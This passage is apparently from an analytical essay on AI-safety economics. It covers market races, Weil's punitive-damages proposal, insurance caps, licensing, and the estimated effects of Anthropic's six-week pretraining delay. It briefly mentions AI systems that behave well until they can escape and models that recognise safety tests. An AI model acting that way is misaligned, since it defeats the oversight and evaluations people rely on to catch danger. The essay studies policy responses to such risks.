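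Even 1% of American output is about $280 billion a year. Jones's calculation is good evidence that people should want far more safety than a company would buy by itself, but it includes no mechanism that would make anyone pay for it. Similarly, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would often rather not build the technology at all, but nothing makes firms follow that choice. In the real markets they describe, firms hand decisions to AI to save money, and those that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.

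*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the choices of competing firms. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk, depending on the circumstances. In some cases, mergers, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor leave society better off. So the models with markets, like the race model of 2013, do not guarantee the rising safety that a planner would choose.

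### Making developers pay beforehand

Governments gave polluters a reason to cut back by charging them. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed something similar for AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts, so Weil would have them add punitive damages earlier, when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked such a catastrophe.

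Suppose a fault in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1% chance of causing a minor accident that costs $50 million. If the developer knows that a court will add $100 billion to the damages for the minor accident, it faces an expected charge of $1 billion before releasing the model. OpenAI's swarm was a near miss of this kind, and ordinary damages for it would have been too small to deter anyone.

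But few companies could pay $100 billion, and the award would be 2,000 times the harm. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the harm or more are constitutional, so the scheme would probably require a change in American law. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. And the scheme gives companies no incentive to prevent faults that cause no minor accidents, such as the fault in a system that behaves well until it can escape.

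Weil would require developers to carry insurance, which deals with part of the first problem. A 1957 law requires American nuclear plants to carry insurance, but it also caps what the industry must pay, now at about $16 billion per accident. An insurer can go bankrupt too, and human extinction would cost it no more than any other disaster that bankrupted it, so its premiums will reflect disasters only up to the size it could survive.

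Officials can refuse a licence because of a forecast, without waiting for an accident and regardless of anyone's ability to pay. Governments also acted on a forecast when they limited CFCs. Amodei wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to run compulsory tests, and he wants the government to be able to block a model's release or its use inside the company. He would also keep liability because he thinks neither approach is enough alone, and Mowshowitz agrees.

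Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power to block models but expects the judgements to be disputed, because the science of measuring these risks is so poor. Poor measurement is the main weakness of licensing. An official who relies on tests that a model can recognise will approve the wrong models, much as Canadian officials set cod quotas from estimates that were too high. But licensing is the only one of the three remedies that could stop a dangerous system before it does harm.

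### Anthropic's six-week delay

Without any law requiring it, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment and other safety projects.

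Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in the part of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He is judging the delay by the size of his company's lead, which also limits how cautious the leader can be in the race model.

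It looks much smaller when judged by its effect on the danger. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so most of the progress toward those capabilities continues too.

A second measure may matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this policy throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence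 by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't confirm each other.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is fair about speed but leaves out how the time would be used. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety instead of capability, they do about twelve person-years of work, and other companies can use whatever Anthropic publishes. The value of that work depends on what they find, and nobody outside the company can judge it yet.

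Worried people chose the delay without being forced into it by an accident or lost sales. Investors did not obviously object. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but shareholders would probably have reacted differently to an expensive delay.

Suppose the next model will bring in an extra $10 billion of profit a year. Delaying it by six weeks would then cost about $1.2 billion. For the shareholders of a trillion-dollar company, that is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of losing everything by at least 0.12 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A two-year delay would cost $20 billion even if no customers left for a rival, so it would have to cut the risk by more than two percentage points for shareholders to come out ahead.
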